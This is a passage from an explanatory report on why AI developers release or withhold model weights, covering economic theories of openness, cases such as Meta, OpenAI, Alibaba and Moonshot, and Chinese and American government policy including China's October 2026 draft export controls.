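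Firms that are behind have the strongest reason to release their best model. An old or small model would have to compete with everyone else's free models, and customers and cloud companies would have little reason to choose it. K3 attracted so much demand because it came close to the leading closed models.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot earn money

Both companies sell hosted access to the models they give away. Most customers can't run such large models, and many prefer to buy from the developer. Moonshot also sells subscriptions to its Kimi app, and K3's licence lets Moonshot negotiate payment from large companies that host the model. RedMonk finds that Chinese firms typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, and until then they face no competition in hosting it.

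DeepSeek's figures suggest that a developer that runs its models efficiently can sell access to them for well above the cost of computing. In early March 2025, it reported that serving its V3 and R1 models for one day used chips that would cost $87,072 to rent. If it had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have taken in $562,027. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because its app and website were free, V3 cost less than R1, and it gave discounts at night. The estimate also left out the cost of training and salaries.

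Competition limits how much a developer can charge for access to its open model. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets any company host V4-Pro without paying DeepSeek, so customers can switch to another host if DeepSeek charges too much. DeepSeek nevertheless raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level in August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. In late November, two DeepSeek models were still the most used on OpenRouter, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But that ranking includes tokens served by other hosts, so the models could have stayed popular while DeepSeek lost business.

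Investors cover costs that revenue does not. RedMonk considers the finances of DeepSeek and Moonshot even less certain than those of the closed laboratories, which can charge for models that nobody else has. Fortune reported in August that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion. Investors at that valuation presumably expect DeepSeek to earn far more than it does now, which might be easier if it kept its best models closed.

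## When does openness pay, and why do firms close again?

A developer can choose whether to release the weights of each new model, and several have changed course. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019, kept its next models closed and published weights again in 2025. Meta became known in AI for its open models, launched a closed one in April 2026 and was releasing weights again by August. Of the 96 models RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some form, and the firm sees no clear industry-wide trend. Economists have proposed several theories of when a firm should open a model, and they differ mainly in how much they assume the firm can earn once the weights are public.

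### Opening when the lead is small

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) considers a technology firm that owns some of the applications that could use a language model, while other companies own the rest. The firm first decides whether to train a model better than the best open one available. If it does, it either releases the weights permanently or keeps them private for another period and then faces the same choice.

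Releasing the weights helps the firm because every company that uses the model also improves it, and a better model makes the firm's own applications more profitable. If the firm keeps the weights private, it has to make all the improvements itself, but it can charge other companies for access. Companies that find the price too high will use and improve a free model instead.

A firm can charge more for access the further its model is ahead of the free one. When the lead is small, access earns less than outside help is worth, so the firm releases its weights; above a certain lead, it keeps them closed. Habibi calls the range of leads in which release is more profitable the "open source window". A firm above the window would gain if the people improving the free model became less effective. It therefore has a commercial reason to support limits on open release, whatever the merits of its safety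 arguments.

Openness pays under the widest range of conditions for firms of intermediate size. A firm with few applications has little use for a better model and would rather collect fees, while a firm that owned nearly every application would do nearly all the improving whether or not it opened the model. Patent filings suggest that no real firm is close to owning nearly every application. IBM filed the most patent applications on generating text, yet they covered only 25% of the technical categories in that field, and Microsoft's covered 12%. Among real firms, the larger ones should therefore be more willing to open their models.

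Habibi tested these predictions on 86 models with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. For every 10 points a model scored above the best open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release its weights. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 points less likely to open a model than other organisations. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 points more likely to do so than other for-profit companies, which made them roughly as open as the non-profits. This last estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 3 to 39 points. The three companies also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to owning applications, such as Google and Microsoft selling cloud services.

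The theory depends on outsiders improving the model that the firm gives away. Habibi checked this by looking at activity on the code-sharing site GitHub after Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. Language-model researchers became 40% to 140% more active there, compared with programmers outside AI. Llama probably caused only part of this increase, since the whole field was booming and OpenAI released GPT-4 three weeks later. More research activity also doesn't necessarily produce something that Meta could use.

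Jamison and Yu used data on 95 open models from five companies to estimate how much a developer gains when others build on its models. For every 100 more developers building on a model, its successor scored about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1, a large increase given the median score of about 0.17. But the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is barely statistically significant.

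Jamison and Yu also found that openness attracts fewer developers as models improve. More open models attracted more developers if they scored below about 0.43, but fewer if they scored higher. The best model in their data scored 0.575. They suggest that the strongest models are too large for most people to run, so the right to download them matters less. By their estimates, a firm therefore has less reason to open its best model. Their theory adds another penalty for opening a model near the frontier, but they assumed this penalty rather than measuring it.

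### Charging for an open model

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the developer can charge for access however open its model is. In the November 2026 version, an established developer first sets a fee and a level of openness, which covers tools and documentation as well as weights. A company that builds applications then decides how much work to put into adapting the model. In a second period, a newcomer offers a rival model, and the application company either stays or switches.

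Openness makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, so people use the application more and the developer collects more fees. It also makes switching easier, because the application company can reuse the published tools with the newcomer's model. Experience works the other way, since much of what the company has learned applies only to the model it already uses. The company stays if

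*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is how much people used the application in the first period, *k* is how much the company learns from each unit of use, and *η* is how open the developer was.

The developer's best strategy depends on *k*. When learning is weak, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave, which Xu and colleagues call "Harvest". When learning is somewhat stronger, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, so the developer keeps the fee high and restricts openness ("Defend"). When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts the fee so that the customer uses the model more and becomes more attached. The developer can then be more open without losing the customer ("Dominate"). The table applies the paper's formulas to the values in one of its illustrations.

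| Strength of learning (*k*) | Strategy | Fee | Openness, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.19 | Harvest | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | Defend | 2.5 | 21% to 28% |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | Dominate | 0.5 | 76% to nearly 100% |

A firm could therefore close a model when its customers become more attached, then open up again when they become even more attached, without changing its mind about safety or the value of openness.

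The theory also gives a reason for caution about forcing firms to open. A developer may charge a low fee because it hopes to keep the customer. If the law required full openness, the developer could no longer keep the customer and would raise the fee at once. Application companies might then do less with the model, which Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if companies can take their experience to another model, and many can, judging by how quickly customers on OpenRouter have switched.

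The two most important assumptions here are that the competing models are about equally capable and that the developer controls the price of access even after full release. In Habibi's theory, by contrast, the difference in capability is the deciding factor. The assumption about price is false for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which any cloud company may host, but closer to true for Kimi K3, which has a stricter licence. Such a licence can give the developer some of the control over price that closed weights would, because large companies that resell access have to pay, even though users can still download the model.

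### Openness as a matter of degree

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) places openness on a scale from 0, where the developer releases nothing, to 1, where it publishes everything, including the training data, without restrictions. A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source and what the penalty is for falling short. The developer and a specialist company then agree on how to split the revenue from the finished product. Next, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

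More openness makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve the model but leaves the specialist with more of the cost of running it. The developer gives up some of its share of the revenue and gains reputation. It may partly open a weak model because few customers would pay for it without the specialist's work. A developer with a strong model can sell it as it is and usually keeps it closed.

Penalties therefore work better on weak models. Suppose the developer would get half the revenue from a closed model, the reputation from a fully open one is worth a tenth of revenue, running costs are negligible, and the regulator sets the threshold halfway up the scale. If the model has a performance of 1 and the specialist barely improves it, the developer complies only if the penalty is at least 0.7. If the model has a performance of 5, the penalty has to be at least 3.5. With a penalty of 1, the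 developer of the weak model would open it, while the developer of the strong one would pay the penalty and stay closed.

Part of this result follows from two assumptions. Qiu and colleagues assume that preparing an open release costs more when the model is more capable, for instance because of safety work, and that an open model earns its developer nothing but reputation. The theory therefore doesn't cover Nvidia, which sells chips to people who use free models.

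The European Union's AI Act gives firms even less reason to open strong models. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk" (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The law therefore mainly rewards firms for opening models they are already inclined to open.

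### Why motives are hard to tell apart

Developers often cite safety when they close a model, and critics often suspect that they are protecting revenue. Both motives lead to similar behaviour. When a firm's model is well ahead of the free ones, the firm can charge more for access. Releasing the model would also carry the most marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people could already do by other means. Once others publish a comparable model, the firm loses less revenue by opening its own and adds less danger. A firm that keeps its best model private and releases older ones could be acting from either motive or both.

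Some evidence can distinguish commercial from safety reasons for closing. A licence that makes large companies pay protects revenue but does nothing to keep the weights from an attacker. The safety explanation would be more convincing if a firm held back a model after publishing its own tests showing the model was dangerous, or if it held back a model it had no plans to sell.

| Developer | Earlier open releases | Change of course | Position in early December 2026 |
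|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama series, from 2023 | Launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open are public; Muse Wonder is closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-1 and GPT-2 | Kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 | gpt-oss has been public since August 2025; leading models are closed |
| Alibaba | Earlier Qwen models | Opened Qwen 3.8-Max under different licences for different sizes | Launched Qwen4-Max in November without its weights |
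| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Adopted a stricter licence for Kimi K3 in July 2026 | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are public |

### Meta

Meta has mixed open and closed approaches since the first Llama, which it licensed for non-commercial use only. It never released the weights of Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in the series. When it launched Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, 2026, Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

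By then Meta had more to lose from openness. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that Meta did not rely on selling access to models, but by July 2026 it was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, which weakened his argument. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Zuckerberg attacked other laboratories for their "very high margins", and notes that Meta can subsidise its prices with advertising revenue.

Hosted access also gave Meta training data. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, customers who let Meta train future models on their requests and the model's answers paid $0.10 per million input tokens, less than a tenth of the standard price. Meta gets no such data from someone who runs a downloaded model privately. Here a closed model benefited from what outsiders did with it, which in Habibi's theory happens only with open models.

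Meta then released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, on August 10. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. On October 15 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark 1.2, under its own licence that limits commercial use. Constellation Research, in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, interprets the return to open weights as a response to a market in which AI had become expensive to run and businesses wanted more control over their models.

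The timing mostly fits the theory that firms open models when their lead is small. *Life After Llama* reports that in April, Muse Spark led on some health and image-related tests but trailed in coding and agent tasks. By October, better Chinese models had been free for months. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam (a model from the American start-up Reflection), more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Keeping Muse Spark 1.2 closed would therefore not have protected much of a lead.

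In Habibi's theory, releasing a model that is worse than the best free one achieves nothing, because everyone uses the best. But in practice, some customers want an American model, and others want one they can run themselves. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

Meta gives safety reasons as well. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of "security and performance", as Kitson reports. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says that the model met the release thresholds in the company's risk framework. Muse Wonder, its more advanced model, stays closed. Meta has published no performance data for Wonder, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would have failed those thresholds or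 whether Meta prefers to sell it. The motive is clearer in the licence for Muse Spark Open, where the $20 million threshold for companies that sell access serves a commercial purpose.

### OpenAI

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, saying people could use it to flood the internet with spam and that it might produce offensive text. It released the full weights nine months later. OpenAI had no paid product to protect at the time, so the safety explanation is more convincing for GPT-2 than for later models.

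In 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API and did not release the weights. It gave both commercial and safety reasons in its announcement. Selling access would help pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse. GPT-3 was also far better than any open model at the time, so Habibi counts the decision as support for the theory that firms with large leads tend to keep their models closed. The decision supports the safety explanation equally well, since a model that far ahead could also have enabled new kinds of misuse.

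When OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025, it had much less to lose on either count. DeepSeek had already made strong models free, and OpenAI kept better ones for paying customers. OpenAI still postponed the release. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests before taking a step it could not reverse.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

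Alibaba first offered Qwen 3.8-Max as a closed model and later released its weights, with commercial restrictions on the larger version only. The motive for these restrictions looks commercial, because anyone can still download the larger version, though worry about misuse could also lead a company to restrict its larger model more tightly. The case resembles the situation that Xu and colleagues describe in their theory. They use Alibaba as their main example because it both publishes models and sells access to them on its own cloud.

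In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and compared it with the leading American models (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). If the comparison is fair, Qwen4-Max was well ahead of the models with freely available weights, and both explanations predict that Alibaba would withhold the weights.

Moonshot has kept releasing weights but under a stricter licence. It published Kimi K2 on terms close to the MIT licence, then tightened them for K3, which was good enough for large cloud companies to want to sell. Moonshot gains from the new terms only if those companies pay, so the motive is again probably commercial. Other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have set some limits on safety grounds.

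Moonshot does not fit Habibi's theory, which predicts that a small firm with few applications will prefer to sell access, especially when its model is unusually good. The theory also predicts that small firms will stop training new models once good free ones exist. Moonshot instead trained K3 and then K3.1 Pro, and released the weights of both. The theory assumes that a firm can serve every customer who is willing to pay. Moonshot could not, because it was short of chips and some foreign customers distrusted it, so it gave up less revenue by opening its models than an American firm of the same size would have. The 86 models Habibi studied also date from before DeepSeek's success, when the leading start-ups were mostly American and mostly closed.

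### Longer waits for the weights

A firm can also announce a model, sell access to it and publish the weights later. RedMonk finds that these delays seem to be getting longer. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1. It released Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in early August 2026 and published the weights about ten weeks later. By then Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so the open model was no longer its best.

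According to RedMonk, American developers often wait 100 days or more after launching a model to release its weights, if they release them at all, while Chinese developers usually take two weeks or less. Moonshot kept to the Chinese schedule with K3.1 Pro. The difference partly reflects how American firms sell their models, since delays are long mainly when a firm wants to earn money from a model before giving it away. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights on launch day because it had built gpt-oss as an open model and wasn't selling it as a closed one first.

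RedMonk thinks early delays were mostly due to safety reviews and recent ones are more likely to be commercial. It also attributes some American reluctance to the fear of distillation. But the length of a delay alone is weak evidence of the reason for it, since a firm can finish its safety tests before it announces a model, or test and sell the model during the same weeks.

The event that ends a delay is more informative about the firm's motive. A firm waiting for safety reasons would publish when it had finished its tests or added safeguards. A firm waiting for commercial reasons would publish when it had something better to sell or when a competitor was about to release a similar model. Meta released Muse Spark Open soon after launching Muse Wonder, and in the same week that Reflection and Mistral announced strong models whose weights were not yet available. That timing fits a commercial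 explanation, but Meta had also given the model extra safety training before release.

Alibaba's next move may be easier to interpret. On the usual Chinese schedule, it would have released the weights of Qwen4-Max by the start of December. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on December 3, which suggests that Alibaba had not done so. If it releases the weights soon after another developer publishes a model of similar quality, revenue and marginal risk will both still be possible explanations for the delay. If it releases them while Qwen4-Max is still well ahead of every open-weight model, neither can have been a decisive reason for keeping them private.

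## Why does China back open weights, and how firmly?

The Chinese government could use law or informal pressure to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they let the developers release all three. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have commercial reasons to publish, and the state may simply tolerate their releases rather than actively want them. Official texts and specialists suggest several benefits the state itself might gain, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

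### What the state might gain

The state clearly wants Chinese industry to adopt AI faster. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) reproduces the official English text of the Chinese leader's keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. Xi called for open source in the same paragraph as the upgrading of traditional industries, so that "all sectors and businesses can benefit from AI". Sheehan considers this upgrading essential to China's plans for AI. Open weights plausibly help because a factory can adapt a model without paying its developer. Xi did not state that connection, so while the speech is direct evidence of the goal, it is only indirect evidence that open weights are meant to serve it.

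Some Chinese users also need models they can run offline. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that government offices, banks and the military can fine-tune a model on classified data only if they hold its weights. They cite two Chinese scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who point out that even a domestic company can cut off access to a closed model. These concerns explain why the state would want weights, but not why the public should have them too, since a Chinese developer could give them to the state privately.

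Open weights may also reduce the damage from US export controls on advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the US, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip. Cheung and Wang argue that China compensates by letting developers around the world improve its models. Chinese chip designers can also tune their hardware to a published model, which reduces reliance on CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI programmers use.

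The evidence that the state thinks this way is moderately good. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made a similar argument in *People's Tribune*, a Communist Party magazine, describing an open-source community as a way to secure technological autonomy while drawing on innovation abroad. But as an academic, he may not speak for the government. If the argument is right, part of Beijing's reason for supporting open weights will disappear once Chinese companies have enough good chips.

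Influence in developing countries is a better documented motive. China promised to help those countries develop AI in both its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and its 2025 "AI+" plan, although neither document presents this help as a way to gain influence. Zhang and Xu openly expect countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it", which they call "using technology to carry rules". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

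Downloading a Chinese model makes a country only somewhat dependent on China, because it can keep running the model whatever Beijing does. Chips and cloud services may tie buyers more closely. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, expects wider use of Chinese models to open export markets for Chinese chips and cloud services.

The evidence for prestige as a motive rests mostly on timing and interpretation. Webster argues that DeepSeek showed China was not as far behind as foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day before Xi's speech, and DigiChina describes the timing as "seemingly coordinated". Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) interprets the speech as a vow to challenge US dominance with open models. Xi was less explicit. He criticised countries that stretch the idea of national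 security too far, but named the US only once, as the place where AI research began.

The explanation with the least evidence is that the state wants to force down American prices. Webster says only that if Beijing wanted to retaliate for the chip controls, cheap open models would threaten the US companies' business. Free models do limit what those companies can charge, but they would do so whether or not Beijing intended it.

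### Nine years of the same phrase

Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" (开源开放) to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. The phrase then meant sharing software and technical advances in general. Its drafters could not have had today's language models in mind, because Google researchers had only just published the paper that made them possible. The 2023 initiative also encouraged open-source AI. In 2026 Xi called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", which Sheehan regards as a restatement of existing policy. The wording has hardly changed, but it now covers models like Kimi K3. Chinese officials also often use "openness" to talk about trade and investment, so the phrase can signal less support for open models than it seems to.

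Xi then said that AI must be "secure and controllable". Webster compares this with China's rules on generative AI, which commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". The government acknowledges that these goals can conflict but insists on both. The word "controllable" is ambiguous. According to Sheehan, in the 2010s it meant roughly that the state should control the technology, and officials later also used it to mean human control over AI systems.

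Xi ended by calling for better measures to prevent "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's forum that this was Xi's first known mention of that risk in AI specifically. She is not sure Chinese leaders mean the same thing by the term as AI safety researchers do.

Xi gave open source one line in his speech, even though much of the speech was addressed to other countries and open models are China's best selling point abroad. Sheehan would have expected a stronger endorsement if China were completely committed to open source. Xi began his conclusion with an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes, which Sheehan tentatively reads as a hint that the policy could change if the technology does.

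### Money at home and offers abroad

State money has helped some of the companies that release weights. In March 2025, Reuters reported that investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into Z.ai, then usually known as Zhipu. Such investments keep a developer in business, but they are poor evidence that the state pays for openness, because Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said its leaders changed their minds after the success of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek itself had grown with money from Liang's hedge fund.

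Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not the only cause, and that this support is not guaranteed to continue.

In his speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, or 1,000 a year for all of them combined. He also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan thinks the training could turn out to be very modest, and suspects that China's weaker economy and shrinking government revenue will limit the other offers.

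The models themselves are probably worth more. Tan reports that Beijing published an action plan for promoting Chinese open-source models abroad and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai with 29 countries. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier to finance development. A bank has to raise money and approve projects, whereas other countries already have the models. The Chinese state can offer them at almost no cost to itself because the developers paid to train them.

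Some countries are using Chinese open models to build their own. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 the consultant George Chen said that Mongolia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan were trying to build models on DeepSeek, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'Marathon at F1 speed'*. It is less clear whether countries will also accept Chinese leadership on AI rules. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been particularly successful, and wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO is different.

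### The July talks

Ten days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Tan, the talks covered both closed and open-weight models. They also covered models the companies had not yet released, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. Nobody can publish weights for Chinese users alone, so keeping an open-weight model from foreigners would in practice mean not publishing it.

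*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, another Washington think tank, links the talks to concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks. It notes that the US had briefly put its own controls on Anthropic's newest models a month earlier. Officials also seem to have worried about losing technology. They raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law and, according to Tan, discussed closer scrutiny of investors in Chinese AI start-ups.

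The discussions do not seem to have led to an order to stop releasing weights. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule.

### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted (allowed only with a licence). The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the commerce ministry's explanation. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models with more than 2 trillion parameters are on the restricted list. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describe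 other entries.

| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Banned | Xinhua |
| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Banned | Global Times |
| AI agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned | Global Times |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Xinhua |
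| Models above 2 trillion parameters | Restricted | Caixin |
| Design of AI chips built in stacked layers | Restricted | Global Times |
| Installing a restricted model locally abroad | Needs a licence | Xinhua |
| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence | Xinhua |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Can qualify for an automatic licence | Yicai Global |
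| Serving foreign users through an API, app or website | Outside the controls | Xinhua |
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the controls | Xinhua |

A company with an automatic licence can export almost as soon as it reports the export. Under the rules in the table, a Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted closed model in a foreign bank's data centre, but could get an automatic one to release the same model to everyone. This presumably does not apply to banned technologies. If the main purpose were to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, the rules would not make it easier to publish a model than to supply it to one customer.

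Arcesati asked in July whether talk of AI export controls came from concern about safety or about losing technology and know-how. The October draft suggests both. The ministry justifies the ban on malicious-code technology by saying someone could use it to attack Chinese infrastructure or defence systems, which is a safety reason. The rules for large models seem better suited to protecting Chinese companies' technology from foreign competitors. Cui Fan, a professor quoted by Global Times, defended the catalogue partly as a way to stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

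The ministry also reused Xi's phrases to explain the draft, but reversed their order from the speech. It listed keeping AI secure and controllable as the draft's first purpose and encouraging open source as the second. The order may mean little, since an export-control office can be expected to list security first.

The 2-trillion-parameter threshold is a crude measure of danger. Kimi K3 and the larger version of Qwen 3.8-Max would have exceeded it, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would not have, even though GLM-5.2 was strong at cyberattack tasks for an open-weight model. The separate entry for vulnerability discovery could cover smaller models if officials apply it to general-purpose models that are good at finding flaws.

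Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules at a roundtable held in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file information with regulators. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers generally could not open technology that bears on national security. Huang Li, another scholar, would forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The October draft also has tiers, but its automatic licences make it much more lenient towards frontier models than Chen's proposal.

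The public could comment on the draft until November 15. From October 16 until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies also have to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, although that model presumably exceeds the threshold, as K3 does. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights later that month, but a rule offering automatic licences would hardly have forced it to withhold them, and it had commercial reasons to wait.

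The automatic licence will largely determine whether the final catalogue restrains open releases. If officials keep this licence, they will mainly get advance notice of what companies plan to publish, but replacing it with an ordinary licence would let them block a release without writing a new law. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear it could shut off the supply of models, but is not doing so.

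### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster expects officials to restrict open releases only if they see a security risk that they can't reduce in other ways and that outweighs the economic and reputational benefits.

Webster thinks open models are unlikely to threaten Communist Party rule by helping dissidents, though people often suggest they eventually will. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to use platforms that verify users' identities and monitor what they write. The models also have some political censorship trained into their weights, and the most capable ones need expensive hardware. Any discontent strong enough to overcome these obstacles would endanger the party with or without AI.

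Webster takes cyberattacks more seriously. A criminal group could use a Chinese model against Chinese systems, or an attack elsewhere could damage China's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did. But China was already vulnerable to hackers, and the US government has stronger models. A new open model adds to the danger mainly if some attacker has the skill, computing power and motive to attack China but lacks a good enough model. Webster does not know whether such attackers exist, and expects Beijing to consider all of these factors rather than a model's test scores alone.

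In August, Webster asked whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first restricted to organisations it trusted. Moonshot has since published K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks in British tests. Either Beijing is willing to accept that level of ability, or its officials did not assess the model as the British testers did. Both possibilities count against predictions that Beijing was about to stop such releases. Shen (2026) quoted one such prediction in July from Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thought China might judge Mythos-like models too dangerous to release openly.

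A demonstration that a model could help someone create a dangerous pathogen might also alarm China's leaders. Webster points out that they could still keep the weights open and require developers to remove hazardous information from the training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. The effectiveness of those measures is disputed, but Beijing might consider them sufficient.

Chinese developers also trail the American leaders, so officials may expect unforeseen dangers to appear in the US first, leaving them time to block the next Chinese release. This is a reasonable basis for waiting, but it is getting weaker, since K3.1 Pro came out only about two months behind the best public closed models. For waiting to work, an American model would have to cause a visible problem, and Chinese officials would have to understand it and act, all within that time.

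Others think Beijing has largely made up its mind. According to Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), Xi's message is that China won't abandon open source. Schaefer still expects stricter rules, mostly more testing before release. Cheung and Wang call the policy a calculated strategy and see less conflict between openness and security than Webster does, because Beijing's idea of security includes not depending on foreign technology. An engineer at Z.ai told them that publishing the largest models changes little, since most people can't run them at a dangerous scale and the US has better ones. That argument is weaker for criminals who can rent chips, and will weaken further as hardware gets cheaper.

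Everyone cited here agrees that China supports open weights now, and Schaefer and Webster both expect more regulation. The main disagreement is about whether a model could become dangerous enough for Beijing to give up the benefits of openness. Since July, officials have discussed a ban and then proposed automatic licences, which favours those who expect openness to continue.

But all of these decisions concerned models that trailed American ones. A Chinese model that was clearly ahead would be a harder case. Its developer could charge foreigners a high price for access, and publishing it would give the US government an ability it lacked. Chinese officials would also have no American experience to learn from before deciding.

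## Why do the United States and other governments disagree over open weights?

The US government has officially encouraged open weights since July 2025, partly for the same reasons as China. A year later, the best open-weight models were Chinese, and some American officials were discussing a ban on using them. Countries without a leading laboratory worry instead that a foreign government can cut off the closed models they rely on. They can keep an open-weight model once they have downloaded it.

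### The American case for open models

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* gives several domestic reasons for wanting open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on a single provider, businesses and government agencies can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. Internationally, the plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It therefore calls for leading open models "founded on American values". The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* notes that developers would still decide whether to release a model. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the support for open models a surprise and a possible opportunity for middle powers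 such as the UK.

The domestic reasons apply to any good open model, whatever country it comes from. An American start-up gets the same control and savings from Kimi K3 as from an equally good American model. But a foreign company that builds on K3 or Qwen does not help make an American model the standard. The domestic reasons and the goal of making American models the standard therefore support the same policy only while the best open models are American.

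### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within a week, according to RedMonk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House science adviser had raised the possibility of sanctions and of banning US companies from using Chinese models. Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the US did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models.

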